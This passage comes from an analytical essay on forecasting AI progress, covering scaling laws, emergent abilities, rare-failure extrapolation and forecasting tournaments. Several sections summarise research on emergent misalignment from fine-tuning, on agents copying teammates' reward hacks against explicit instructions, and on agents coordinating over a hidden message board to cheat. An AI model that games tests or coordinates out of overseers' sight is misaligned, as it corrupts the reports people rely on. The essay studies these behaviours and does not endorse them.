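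Even a clear result from such an experiment might not apply to most users of AI. They don't have a chatbot's weights and couldn't use them by hand if they did, so their uncertainty about its behavior comes mostly from missing information. Logical uncertainty is a more plausible explanation when people already know the simpler facts from which a prediction would follow. For example, Evans's explanation of emergent misalignment relies mainly on facts about training that researchers already knew. They may have failed to predict the result because they hadn't put these facts together, but hindsight bias might also make the argument seem more obvious than it was. The team's survey could have helped settle this if it had asked some researchers to answer immediately and others to think for an hour first.

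## Scale effects from larger models, more uses and more agents

Even careful predictions based on a small model, a short test or a single agent can be wrong for a much larger model, a billion uses or a team of agents. A larger model is a different system, trained separately. More uses give a system's rare behavior more chances to appear, even though the system itself hasn't changed. Adding agents can change how each one behaves, because agents react to what the others have done.

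Larger models, more uses and more agents have all produced results that researchers call surprising. But for most of these results nobody recorded a forecast beforehand, so they don't count as measured mispredictions.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

During pre-training, developers score a language model by its average log loss on the next token. This loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the most common formula for it:

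loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the other quantities from smaller models. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. If *α* is 0.3, increasing the number of parameters tenfold halves the second term.

Particular abilities don't always follow such a regular curve. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3 adding three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. On the exam questions of MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%. The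 paper compares this to weather, since a single day's weather is harder to predict than the seasonal average.

Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of similar cases. It defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models.

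Extrapolation would have failed badly for three-digit addition. A forecaster who saw only the versions below 6 billion parameters, and gave the largest version a 1% chance on each problem, would have had an average log loss of 3.69. Someone who knew only that the largest version solved 80% of the problems could have averaged 0.50 at best. The 3.69 is calculated from a simple rule, not from a person's forecasts. The 2022 papers showed that some curves are hard to extrapolate, but they did not collect forecasts of them.

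### Whether the scoring creates the jumps

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a task has 50 steps, the model has to get every step right, and mistakes are independent, then:

chance of success = (accuracy per step)^50

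| Accuracy per step | Log loss per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.223 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 7.7% |
| 98% | 0.020 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 60% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 95% |

If a task requires 50 independent steps to all be correct, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from about 0.5% to about 60%. A small test can make the change look even more abrupt. At 90% accuracy per step, a test of 100 such tasks has about a 60% chance of containing no successes, which would make the model seem to lack the ability completely.

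A sudden jump of this kind may still be predictable. If accuracy per step rises steadily in smaller models, researchers can use it to calculate when larger models will start to complete whole tasks. The calculation depends on mistakes being independent. A model that notices and corrects its errors will do better than calculated, and one whose early mistake disrupts every later step may fail in ways the formula doesn't capture.

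The same arithmetic explains only part of the jump in addition. If every answer had three digits and mistakes on each digit were independent, the scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would imply that GPT-3 got about 22%, 43% and 93% of individual digits right. That improvement is more gradual but still large.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this objection. On six tasks, they found that log loss was improving in small models even while the usual scores stayed close to chance. But they pointed out that some classification tasks also show jumps, even though classification doesn't require getting a long chain of steps right. They also couldn't tell from the improvement in log loss at what model size the usual scores would start to rise.

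*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden on a pass-or-fail score but gradual on a finer one. For a forecaster, the answer depends on what they are trying to predict. A user who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from a model that gets two of three digits right, so a forecast for that user should use the pass-or-fail score.

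### Jumps that remain under finer scoring

In later experiments, finer scoring did not remove every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same text. Models with the same pre-training loss did about equally well on 12 sets of tasks, whatever their size. On eight of these sets, performance improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematics word problems, models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. For the exam questions, the researchers also tracked the probability that the models gave to the right answer, which can change gradually, and found the same threshold.

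*Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4%, but raises that of one wrong answer from 1% to 5%. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it is better at predicting the right answer.

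Researchers measured how closely results on each question correlated with training compute. On a science exam, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used only the log probability of the right answer. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the right answer with the other options. Using the Brier score, which changes gradually, did not restore the lost predictability.

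Chance in training can also produce a jump in performance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. They repeated the training hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the network's starting connection strengths. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would see a sudden jump when a model happened to fall in the successful group.

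Language models with half a billion parameters showed a similar split when researchers reset part of each network and retrained it with 80 different seeds. Some of the models never learned to answer in multiple-choice format and scored near zero, while others scored at least as well as guessing. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format. The split remained when the researchers used a gradual measure of loss.

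If this also happens in the largest models, some of the error in forecasting their abilities is irreducible. A forecaster who knows only that half of all training runs succeed can't expect a log loss below 0.69 when predicting a particular run. Whether this happens in the largest models is hard to check, because nobody can afford to train a leading model 80 times.

### How predictable abilities are in practice

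Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, estimated how common irregular results are by re-examining an earlier study of 46 tasks. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend, or was too noisy to extrapolate. The same task could also behave differently in different studies. Performance on a set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another. The two studies differed in the number of answer choices given to the models, among other things.

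They describe this as a problem with current practice, which might improve. The 2026 study by Lourie, Cho and colleagues supports that hope for pre-training loss. The team fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no regular curve. When they tried 256 and used the best at each size, the formula predicted well. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a forecaster who extrapolates from badly tuned small models will draw the wrong curve.

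Abilities remain harder to predict than loss. Lourie and colleagues conclude from the literature that careful scoring reduces the irregularity but doesn't remove it. They also accept that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they trained on the same data, even when nobody can predict those abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The evidence best fits the view that all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates many jumps and creates some, but that others remain under every score researchers have tried.

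A few people recorded what they expected of larger models. Forecasters had predicted scores on MMLU, and *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced Gopher, reports that the model exceeded their expectations. They mispredicted one of the best-known jumps in performance, although such forecasts also depend on who trains which models and when.

The other example is weaker. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. According to Wei and colleagues, its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be responsible, and proposed training a differently designed model of similar size. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no major change in design, later beat chance. GPT-3's developers had not said that a larger model would fail, so PaLM's success is evidence against their explanation more than against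 any forecast.

### Emergent misalignment in larger models

Model size can also affect unwanted behavior. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code made GPT-4.1 more broadly misaligned than GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. They saw almost no effect in GPT-4o-mini and very little in GPT-3.5. They also cite two studies that found more misalignment in a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters than in one with 8 billion.

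The comparison between the Qwen3 models is more informative than the one between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which differ in much more than size. Betley and colleagues think that larger models are better at inferring the malicious intention behind the training examples, and that weak models could hardly manage such advanced reasoning. They accept that it is difficult to prove a weak model incapable of this reasoning. But training on bad medical or financial advice has made small models misaligned too, so there is no fixed size below which a model is safe.

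Emergent misalignment is stronger in more capable models, so a company that tested its fine-tuning data on a small model could have seen nothing wrong and then released a misaligned large one. The researchers who discovered the effect knew of nobody who had predicted it. The correct guess that it would be stronger in more capable models came only after they had published their first results.

### Rare behavior in a billion uses

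A behavior that occurs once in ten million responses has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 responses. In a billion responses, it should appear about 100 times.

A developer has to infer the failure rate from a test. If 10,000 responses contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, since a test of that size would miss a failure that common about 5% of the time. At that rate, a billion responses would contain about 300,000 failures. A test with no failures is therefore good evidence that the next response will be fine, but very weak evidence that no user will ever see the failure.

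Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by looking at how close the model came to failing. A model samples its output, so a query that got a safe answer might have got a harmful one on another attempt. They therefore estimate the probability, *p*, that each query in the test produces the harmful behavior. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but some are much larger, and the largest contribute most of the risk.

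They then convert each probability into a score:

score = −ln(−ln(*p*))

The highest scores tend to rise by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, explains why this pattern is common in the extremes of many kinds of data. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

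In the invented example below, −ln(*p*) shrinks by a quarter at each step, which raises the score by 0.29.

| How rare the query is | −ln(*p*) | Chance that it produces the behavior | How the forecaster knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16 | 0.00001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 | 0.0006% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 0.01% | Extrapolation |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6.75 | 0.1% | Extrapolation |

A developer who tests 1,000 queries will probably see no harmful answers, but can estimate that the riskiest of 100,000 queries will produce a harmful answer about once in 1,000 attempts.

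### How accurate the extrapolations are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries designed to get several Claude models to give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of answers. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

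Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten but the average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Because the probabilities were so small, even these errors averaged less than 2 percentage points.

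Forecasts that are too low give developers a false sense of security, unlike forecasts that are too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In one application, the method's forecasts were slightly too high on average, and the overestimate grew the further ahead it predicted, as one would expect from a scale effect.

The test queries and the later ones came from the same source, so these results don't show how well the method works under a distribution shift. Real users might ask different questions from testers, or change their questions once they learn what works.

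Even without such a shift, a small test can miss a rare kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while ten billion uses would contain about a hundred. If the rare prompts are unrelated to the common ones, no method of extrapolating from the common ones can predict how the model will respond to the rare ones.

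Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. They also show that random variation in a small test tends to push the forecast up, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts, which used more uniform, machine-written queries, were more often too high.

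To reduce the error, they fine-tuned the model so that its riskiest responses lie closer to the straight line, instead of changing the method. The version of this training that changes the model least reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

All of these forecasts come from a formula. The formula's errors can be measured because it never used the larger set of queries, but neither study asked people how often they expected a rare failure to appear. Reporting a clean test is not the same as predicting that no failure will occur in a billion uses. Some developers may expect none, while others may know that a failure too rare to appear in the test can still occur across that many uses.

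### Cheating that spreads among agents

More copies of a model also work side by side, and they can influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified.

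When Vaid had agents work alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which an automated check labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Suppose a developer who had only watched these agents work alone forecast a 7% chance that an agent would cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The developer's expected log loss would be 2.50, compared with 0.23 for someone who knew the true rate. This is a forecaster shift as much as a scale effect, because the developer has never observed an agent with a cheating teammate.

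In live teams, both agents might have cheated for a shared reason, such as a problem that makes cheating easy. Vaid therefore also planted records that differed only in how many accepted cheats they contained.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

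Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that the ranking may depend on the setting, since other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The label made a large difference, but rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of the 172 cheats it checked, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. Because the record included code that passed the test, it may have shown agents how to cheat as well as suggesting that cheating was allowed.

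Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later, compared with 12% at the same point when honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, the cheating rate was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbor and 2% among the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating doesn't always spread through a large network that contains a cheater.

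The number of agents had little effect by itself. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. But a larger group is more likely to contain a first cheater for others to copy. If each agent has a 2% chance of cheating without an example, a group of 7 has a 13% chance of containing at least one cheater, and a group of 256 has a 99% chance.

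Unlike most research on scale, these experiments came with recorded predictions. Vaid planned each experiment knowing the earlier results, and before running it committed to a design, a main outcome and an interval in which each result should fall. The prediction files are due to come out with the published article. No one else took part, so the experiments don't show what developers or users would have expected. Researchers could easily find out by telling developers and users how an agent behaves alone and asking how often it would cheat in each of Vaid's conditions.

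In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR published an investigation of coordinated behavior outside such experiments, among about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that bad behavior spread through the group, but cautions that it isn't yet clear how strong this influence was. The agents probably found the message board they used only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. So the agents that read the messages may already have been more inclined to misbehave, whereas Vaid decided which agents would see a cheat.

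## Forecasts of what AI will be able to do by a given date

Few of the surprises attributed to scale came with recorded forecasts, but since 2019 several organizations have collected forecasts of what AI will achieve by a particular date. Many of these can now be scored because their dates have passed. Most forecasts of test scores were too low. The errors in forecasts of usefulness are less consistent, although the best-documented one is a large overestimate.

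### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, recruited 89 superforecasters (generalists with excellent records in earlier tournaments) and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They forecast the answers to 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025.

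Four of those answers were about AI systems' results on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
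| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These percentages appear to be the chance of a result at least as good as the actual one. If so, the outcome set the threshold, and the usual baseline of 0.69 doesn't apply. A calibrated forecaster's percentages would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, giving an expected log loss of 1.00. The superforecasters' average log loss on these four was 2.60, and the experts' was 1.55.

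Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So these forecasters weren't generally pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate about climate technology but less accurate about AI.

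### Trend extrapolation as a baseline

The institute also compared forecasters with two simple rules. One assumes that nothing changes, and the other, trend extrapolation, assumes that the recent rate of change continues. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule across the resolved questions. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat trend extrapolation.

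The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who assumed no change would have been badly wrong about MATH. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad result, or that people forecasting AI should rely on trend lines instead of judgment.

Trend extrapolation also depends on judgment more than it seems to, because the forecaster has to choose the period and decide what is growing steadily. The best score on the MATH benchmark was about 7% in 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected 12.7% by the middle of 2022, but a model reached 50.3%. Extending a straight line through the 2021 and 2022 scores would have given a forecast of about 94% for mid-2023. The actual score was 69.6%, so that forecast would have missed by 24 points, while assuming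 no change from 2022 would have missed by 19.

Some of the error in these forecasts was clearly avoidable. In July 2022, the median Hypermind forecast for the MMLU score a year later was 72.5%. The actual score was 86.4%, which Hypermind's forecasters had considered very unlikely. Metaculus forecasters, answering the same question at about the same time, had considered a score that high quite possible.

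Metaculus did less well in a tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the site's combined forecasts on the 69 questions (of 111) with clear answers. The average score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site. The scale is logarithmic, higher is better, and spreading probability evenly over the possible range scores 0. About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread, but the rest were bad enough to pull the average down.

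Prieto found that forecasters in that tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks, overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market value. Across all subjects combined, the forecasts leaned neither high nor low.

### Forecasts for 2025

Later forecasts of test scores were more accurate, at least among people who follow AI closely. Around the start of 2025, 421 people completed a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most had some professional or academic experience with AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared the median forecasts with the actual results.

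| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
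| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

(Three starting values include OpenAI's o3 model, which some participants hadn't heard about when they answered.)

The median forecast beat the no-change rule on all five tests, though only slightly on SWE-bench Verified. The revenue forecast was about half the actual figure. Part of the error came from an outdated starting value, but revenue also grew 4.8-fold, and Epoch AI points out that tripling even the correct starting value of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

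Survey participants also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the average log loss was 0.72, slightly worse than answering 50% for each. Many participants had doubted that models could meaningfully help non-experts with such weapons.

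Some people made the opposite error and predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, describes AI research becoming fully automated in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's authors, estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

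Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found a similar ordering. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and events they expected within six months typically took six to 18. Todd admits that he underestimated it too, although people complained at the time that he had believed the companies' hype.

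A survey of forecasts about AI progress in 2026 closed in January. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey covers test scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its questions run to the end of the year.

### What experts expected of 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters regularly since 2025. Many of its questions concern 2030 or 2040, but some developments have already outpaced the forecasts.

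The seven Millennium Prize Problems are famous mathematics questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts between August 18 and September 15, 2025, how likely AI was to solve one of them, or substantially help to. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, according to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), and a 20% chance by 2030, according to the news site Aigazine.

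Less than a year later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in September 2026. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Anthropic's Claude, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) confirmed it.

The 60% forecast has a respectable log loss of 0.51 because the event happened well before 2040. The experts were wrong about the timing. If we spread their 20% evenly over the years to 2030, they gave the first year roughly 4%, for a log loss of about 3.2.

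The panel also seems to have underestimated how fast METR's time horizons would grow. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On April 20, 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

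Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by December would mean a doubling about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would reach about 7.5 hours by the end of the year and eight hours soon afterwards, whereas the median expert had expected eight hours by 2030. This comparison is rough, because the 3.6-month estimate comes from horizons at 50% success and wasn't available to the panel in April.

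Panelists have begun to revise their expectations upward. They were asked twice, nine months apart, to rate on a ten-level scale how important AI will be by 2040. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Forecasters who have already allowed for the progress they expect should revise down about as often as up. A long series of upward revisions would therefore suggest that they had underestimated the pace of progress, but a single small revision is weak evidence of this.

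### Developers who expected AI to save time

Test scores don't directly measure how much a system helps someone do their job. In a trial from February to June 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks from open-source projects they knew well and to forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) compares the forecasts with the results.

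| Source of estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers forecast that a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it, but it took about 119.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks were long. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they misjudged the difference AI would make, and working with it didn't correct them. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Some also said that using AI took less effort, which is easy to confuse with taking less time.

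Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and the developers already knew the code very well. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The researchers warn against assuming the same result for smaller projects or unfamiliar code.

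The measured slowdown is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The forecasts of a large speedup are far outside that interval, so the trial is much stronger evidence that these forecasts were wrong than that AI slowed people down by any particular amount.

Later results point toward a speedup. In an experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both intervals include zero. The true speedup was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

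Developers' forecasts may also give some indication of which tasks AI helps with. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-examined the data and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit, compared with 6% overall.

Larger figures come from self-reports and less direct methods. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an unnecessary interactive dashboard. METR's employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

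METR (2026) also estimated time savings from the records of seven technical staff who used Claude Code in January. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks the staff gave to the AI, but METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the true benefit.

In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot that gave everyone the same task of speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Using a fixed task avoids the problem of developers choosing their own, but the pilot compared two AI models, so it can't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

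No later experiment cleanly repeats the original comparison with current tools. The 2025 forecast of a 24% saving was wrong for the tools those developers had, but a similar forecast today might be right or too low.

### Which causes fit the errors

The most natural explanation for the low forecasts of test scores is that forecasters misjudged growth. The 2022 tournament ended a month before ChatGPT's release, so its participants couldn't have known how much money companies would soon spend on AI. Forecasts of company revenue for 2025 were also far too low, even those from people who expected rapid progress.

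Faster growth in computing power doesn't seem to fully explain why forecasters underestimated AI test scores. In the Metaculus tournament, they overestimated computing power and still underestimated test scores, which suggests that they misjudged how much methods would improve. Prieto notes that some questions were about supercomputers used mainly for scientific simulations, which weakens this evidence. But the 2022 jump in MATH scores also depended on methods, since it came from a Google model trained further on mathematical and scientific text.

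Methods may now be improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is roughly right, even a careful extrapolation of the older trend would have underestimated progress.

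Using human difficulty as a guide fits some of the misses. The Olympiad is extremely hard for people, and it produced the largest error in the tournament. In the 2025 survey, some participants explained their low forecasts for Cybench by saying how hard the test was, without extrapolating its earlier scores. (Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.)

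In 2025 the forecast for FrontierMath, which challenges professional mathematicians, was almost exactly right, while the forecast for simple computer tasks was about 13 points too low. This is the opposite of what we would expect if how hard a test is for people were the main cause of the underestimates. Abilities that appear suddenly in larger models could explain individual jumps, but not why forecasts for so many different tests were too low.

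Neither explanation accounts for the developers' overestimate. The developers and the experts may have assumed that a model with high test scores would be about as useful as a person with the same scores, but tests often measure only part of a job. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that AI agents could often write the main part of a solution on some of these projects, but left out documentation or tests and broke the projects' style rules. Such code could pass an automatic test of whether it works, but the developer would still have to finish the job.

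There is still a gap between models' benchmark scores and their ability to do useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

Forecasters can understand this problem and still predict high scores. When the panel forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting, the median superforecaster gave the earliest date, 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that many who expected an early win also thought it would mean little. One of their reasons was that developers enter many systems, so one might eventually pass the mark by luck. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this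 argument.)

Distribution shift may have contributed to the experts' error about developers. Two earlier experiments with artificial programming tasks had found speedups of 56% and 21%. The experts' forecasts of 38% and 39% fall between those figures, and would have been reasonable if AI sped up work on familiar, complicated projects as much as it sped up unfamiliar exercises.

However, the contrast between low forecasts of test scores and high forecasts of usefulness is easy to exaggerate. The main evidence that people overestimated usefulness is one trial with 16 developers and tools from early 2025. Revenue, which is at least a rough measure of what customers think AI is worth, was nearly twice the forecast. Misjudged growth explains the low forecasts of test scores and revenue well. The trial's result is better explained by tests that miss part of the job, but neither explanation seems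 to cover everything.

### Why ten misses may count as one

A forecaster who underestimates scores on ten tests may have made only one mistake. A new model that is better at mathematics is usually also better at programming and using a computer. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five tests in the 2025 survey are quite closely correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability. Someone who expects that level to rise too slowly will tend to underestimate scores on every test.

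If *n* forecast errors are equally variable and each pair has correlation *r*, their average is only as informative as the average of a smaller number of unrelated errors:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) *r*)

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of misses out of ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

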